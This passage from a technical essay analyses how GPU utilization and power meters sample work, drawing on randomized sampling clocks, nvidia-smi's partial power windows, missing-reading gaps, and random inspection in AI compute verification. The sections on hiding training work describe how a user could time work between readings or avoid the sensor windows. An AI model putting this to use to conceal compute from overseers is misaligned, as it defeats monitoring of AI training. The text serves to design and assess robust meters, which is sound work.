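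For ordinary workloads, fixed polling is often good enough. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* tests it for the SM clock speed, a point reading that changes constantly. During one long matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, but its standard deviation was only 32 MHz, or 2.4% of the average. The paper also reports 50-minute tests on a GB200, a newer NVIDIA chip, including one with a load that alternated between large and small matrices every 10 seconds. With readings every 30 seconds instead of every second, the utilization estimate of about 55% stayed within 0.22 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. However, none of the loads stopped during the tests, and nobody adapted them to the readings, so the tests provide little evidence about how well polling works when a user does so.

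### Randomized sampling clocks

Operating systems had this problem decades before GPUs did. Many of them measured processor time by checking which program was running at each tick of a clock and recording the whole interval as that program's. The same clock often started and stopped the programs, and work that always began just after a tick and ended before the next one was never counted. *deamon help*, a 1991 newsgroup post by Sears, relays a warning from the programmer Chris Torek that on many systems of the time a program could use more than 80% of the machine with none of that use recorded. The error could also go the other way. An interrupt that regularly arrived 1 ms before the tick could be recorded as taking the full 10 ms between ticks.

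*A Randomized Sampling Clock for CPU Utilization Estimation and Code Profiling* (McCanne and Torek, 1993) addresses this problem by taking the readings from a separate clock with random intervals. The file *kern_clock.c* (1996) in NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, uses two timers in this way. The main one keeps time, and the second, randomized if the hardware allows it, estimates how much processor time each program uses. According to a comment in the code, an adversary could otherwise give up the processor just before every tick and never accumulate any time. On machines without a second timer, the system falls back on the main clock, with a warning in the comment that the result will not be accurate.

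Liedtke's version keeps the fixed intervals but takes one reading at a random point within each. If $f_k$ is the share of interval $k$ that contains work, the chance that all the readings miss it is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-f_k) \;\leq\; (1-f)^n$$

where $f$ is the average of the $f_k$. Uneven work is therefore at least as easy to detect as the simple formula suggests, and a burst that fills a whole interval is certain to be seen.

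This scheme has a weakness if the user can notice a reading, for example by watching the polling program run. After each reading, the user knows there will not be another until the next interval begins. Readings fall halfway through the interval on average, so a user who reacted quickly enough could work unsampled for half of the total time.

Poisson sampling prevents users from timing their work to fall between readings. The chance of a reading in the next millisecond doesn't depend on when the last one occurred, so a user who notices one reading can't predict the next. At an average rate of $\lambda$ readings a second, a user who works for $W$ seconds in total avoids every reading with probability $e^{-\lambda W}$. An average of one reading a second is therefore enough to detect 4.6 seconds of work with 99% probability, whether the work is continuous or split into many short pieces.

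The theorem behind this is called "Poisson arrivals see time averages", or PASTA. Baccelli and colleagues state that the average of observations made at the times of a Poisson process converges to the average from continuous observation. They credit Ronald Wolff's 1982 proof with making the theorem easy to apply, because it requires only that the system's past not influence when future observations happen. A meter that skipped readings whenever the GPU was busy would violate this condition.

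Baccelli and colleagues think network engineers rely on PASTA too much. Many other random spacings also give the right average, such as intervals drawn uniformly between 0.9 and 1.1 times the mean. Poisson spacing can even be less precise for the same number of readings, because some readings fall close together and provide mostly the same information. They therefore recommend random spacing with a guaranteed minimum separation.

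That advice suits network traffic, which is assumed to be independent of the test packets. A user who is hiding work, however, can react to the readings. With a minimum gap of 0.9 seconds, a user who noticed a reading would have 0.9 seconds to work before the next one. Either method works if the user cannot detect readings, but if they might, Poisson spacing is worth the small loss of precision. In both cases, the random times must come from a source that the user cannot predict or alter.

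Torek later preferred counting to sampling. In the mailing-list message *vmstat*, Torek (2000) recommends reading the processor's cycle counter, on machines that have one, at each point of interest and subtracting the previous value. GPM does the same with SM cycles. Random timing then doesn't make the total more accurate, because no time between readings goes unobserved.

### Power readings that cover a quarter of the time

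A reading labeled "average" can leave out most of the interval. GPU power is the best-measured example. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs by switching a load on and off at a controlled rate while nvidia-smi reported the power. They also measured some of the cards with an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second. To find the length of time nvidia-smi was averaging over, they averaged the true power over windows of different lengths and looked for the one that best reproduced its output.

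On the A100, the power reading from nvidia-smi changed every 100 ms but covered only the last 25 ms, so work done in the other 75 ms did not affect it. In one run, the readings for four executions of the same kernel ranged from 80 to 200 watts. On the V100, the reading covered 10 ms of every 20 ms, and on Turing GPUs it covered the full 100 ms.

If a burst of length $L$ falls at a random time, and the sensor covers $w$ out of every $\Delta$, the chance that the reading includes any of it is

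$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{w+L}{\Delta}\right)$$

On an A100, a 10 ms burst has a 35% chance of affecting the reading, while a burst longer than 75 ms always affects it. The windows start when the GPU boots and recur at regular intervals, so they are not random in the sense that the detection formula requires. Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to choose or synchronize the windows' timing.

With a load that repeated every 100 ms, errors in the energy figures on the A100 had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting a few 25 ms delays shifted the load relative to the windows, much as randomizing the sampling times would, and reduced the standard deviation to below 5%. For nine ordinary benchmarks, a procedure that combined repeated runs, such delays where needed and a correction for the sensor's slow response cut the average error from 39% to 5%. The remaining 5% came from the sensor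 itself, so changing the timing could not remove it.

NVIDIA has since changed what the standard reading means on some GPUs. Drivers released after March 2023 offer a one-second average and an "instant" option. On the H100, Yang and colleagues found that the instant option still covered 25 ms and that the default was now the one-second average. They describe this average as a running average of the instant readings. If that holds for the H100, the default reading combines ten 25 ms windows and still covers only a quarter of each second. The A100 kept its 25 ms window under every driver they tried. *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025) summarizes NVIDIA's documentation as also specifying a one-second average for Ampere and newer GPUs, except for the A100's chip.

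Coverage was worse on the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU. Out of every 100 ms, the instant option covered 20 ms of GPU activity and 10 ms of CPU activity, and it mixed the two into one figure that users could easily mistake for the GPU's alone.

Researchers now often use the GPU's running total of energy instead of power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) does so because one-second averages blur short stretches of text generation. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes the total as exact for its purpose, since the hardware itself adds up the energy. Kimpson and colleagues are more careful, because NVIDIA does not document whether the A100's energy total uses the same 25 ms windows and publishes no accuracy figure for it.

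If the A100 calculates its energy total by multiplying each 25 ms reading by four, the total also omits work done in the other 75 ms. The Aachen data cannot show whether this happens, because they come from H100s and cover one-minute intervals. Each interval would contain 600 windows, enough for most errors to average out. A direct test would repeat Yang and colleagues' 100 ms load on an A100 and compare the energy total with an external meter. The SM and tensor counts from GPM do not depend on the power sensor, so this doubt does not apply to them.

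### Missing readings are not zeros

A meter can also miss work when a reading never arrives. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) trained 500 small image-recognition models on an H100 and polled nvidia-smi for power ten times a second. They compared the resulting energy with the measurement from an external meter on the server's power supplies, minus an estimate for the other components.

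In 39% of the 53,850 epochs, the program collected ten readings or fewer, although an average epoch lasted 11.8 seconds and should have produced about 118. The epochs with so few readings all appeared to use little power. Across individual epochs, the correlation between the two energy figures was 0.64. It rose to 0.95 when the epochs with few readings were left out, and a later test that read NVML directly, without nvidia-smi, reached 0.99.

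The original method's totals over whole training runs also had a correlation of 0.99, so checking only the totals would not have revealed the fault. The correlation could also be high if all the totals were too low by a similar proportion. Storing the number of readings with each value would have revealed the fault immediately.

*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* applies a stricter rule in its software. The program records whether each energy figure came from the energy total or from sampled power, which serves as a fallback because many workstation and consumer GPUs lack the energy total. If both fail, the program stores an explicit "none". An automatic test checks that a zero is never treated as a measurement, because a counter that silently returned zero would have exaggerated the paper's energy savings.

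For a meter, the honest way to report a gap is as a range. If the records show $W_{\text{seen}}$ hours of work and $T_{\text{gap}}$ hours are missing, the true figure satisfies

$$W_{\text{seen}} \;\leq\; W \;\leq\; W_{\text{seen}} + T_{\text{gap}}$$

If a GPU's record for a day shows six busy hours and is missing one hour, counting the missing hour as idle gives a total of six busy hours. Scaling up from the other 23 hours gives 6.3, which is fair only if the gap was unrelated to the work. The true total is between six and seven hours, even if the user caused the gap on purpose. A regulator could count every gap as fully busy, which would remove any benefit from creating one but somewhat disadvantage engineers who pause collection to use a profiler.

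Long gaps make the range useless. A user who paused collection as often as Alibaba Cloud's limits (described earlier) allow would have readings for only 2.2 hours of the day and none for the other 21.8.

### What hiding would cost a training job

To hide work from point readings, a user has to keep the GPU idle whenever a reading could come. If readings come once a second and the user can predict each one to within a 10 ms range, the GPU must be idle 1% of the time. A 200 ms range raises this to 20%, and if a reading can come at any moment, no time is safe. With Poisson readings averaging one a second, a user who wanted a 50% chance that no reading would fall during the work could run the GPU for a total of 0.7 seconds a day.

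A training job can be split up to avoid predictable readings with little inconvenience. A training step has many kernels, most of them far shorter than a second, and a program can wait between two of them without losing its results. The GPUs in the Princeton job computed for about six seconds between exchanges, so they had no natural pause at every one-second reading, but adding short pauses would have lengthened each step only slightly.

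Avoiding the A100's power windows would slow the job more. Each GPU would have to stop for a quarter of the time, so a 90-day run would take 120 days. This is the best case for the user, in which each GPU pauses on its own schedule and catches up before the next exchange. Some ways of splitting a model over several GPUs require exchanges within every layer, so one GPU's pause holds up the rest. If the windows of 16 GPUs start at random times, all 16 are outside their windows only about 1% of the time, and the job would take about 100 times as long.

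Some point readings are hard to evade because the quantity they measure changes slowly. A training program keeps the model in GPU memory while it waits. Moving 60 GB to CPU memory at 50 GB/s takes 1.2 seconds, and moving it back takes just as long, so a user could not clear the memory between readings one second apart. A GPU that should be idle but has 60 GB allocated deserves a closer look, although allocated memory does not prove that any work took place. An external power meter that adds up energy continuously, like the one in Aachen, provides a further check that does not depend on the GPU's own sensor.

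### Random inspection in compute verification

Proposals for verifying AI training have used the same probabilities on a larger scale. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, an early example by Yonadav Shavit from 2023, describes software on the chip that occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural-network weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps records of how training produced those weights, and inspectors check the snapshots from a sample of chips.

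Here $f$ can be the share of chips used in a forbidden training run. If the run uses 1,000 chips out of 100,000, inspecting 459 random chips gives a 99% chance of finding at least one from the run, provided that every chip in the run has saved a revealing snapshot. The snapshots remain available afterward, so the inspector doesn't have to arrive during the run. Training in bursts would not do much to hide the run, because the weights usually stay in memory between bursts.

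Some later proposals went back to polling at fixed intervals. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) considers three ways to check that strangers' computers in a shared network ran the AI model a customer paid for. One is to collect memory use and GPU utilization through nvidia-smi, at most every 0.1 seconds, and compare the series with a reference run. The paper tests the other two and leaves this one for future work. The readings would be predictable, and much of a job lasting less than 0.1 seconds could fall between them. Rahman and Tajdari's method of recognizing training also polls at fixed intervals. Polling at random times with the same average rate would make the readings unpredictable and add almost no overhead, although a method that looks for patterns over time would have to allow for the uneven spacing.

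The secure meters of O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues and the running log of Petrie and Aarne instead accumulate counts on or beside the chip. This is clearly a better way to measure the amount of computation than inspection, which would need 990,000 random observations to measure a 1% share to within 1% of its value. But a count of tensor cycles doesn't show whether the chip was training a model or answering users' requests. The snapshots and training records in Shavit's design address that question, so an inspector with a complete count could still use random checks to find out what the cycles were for.
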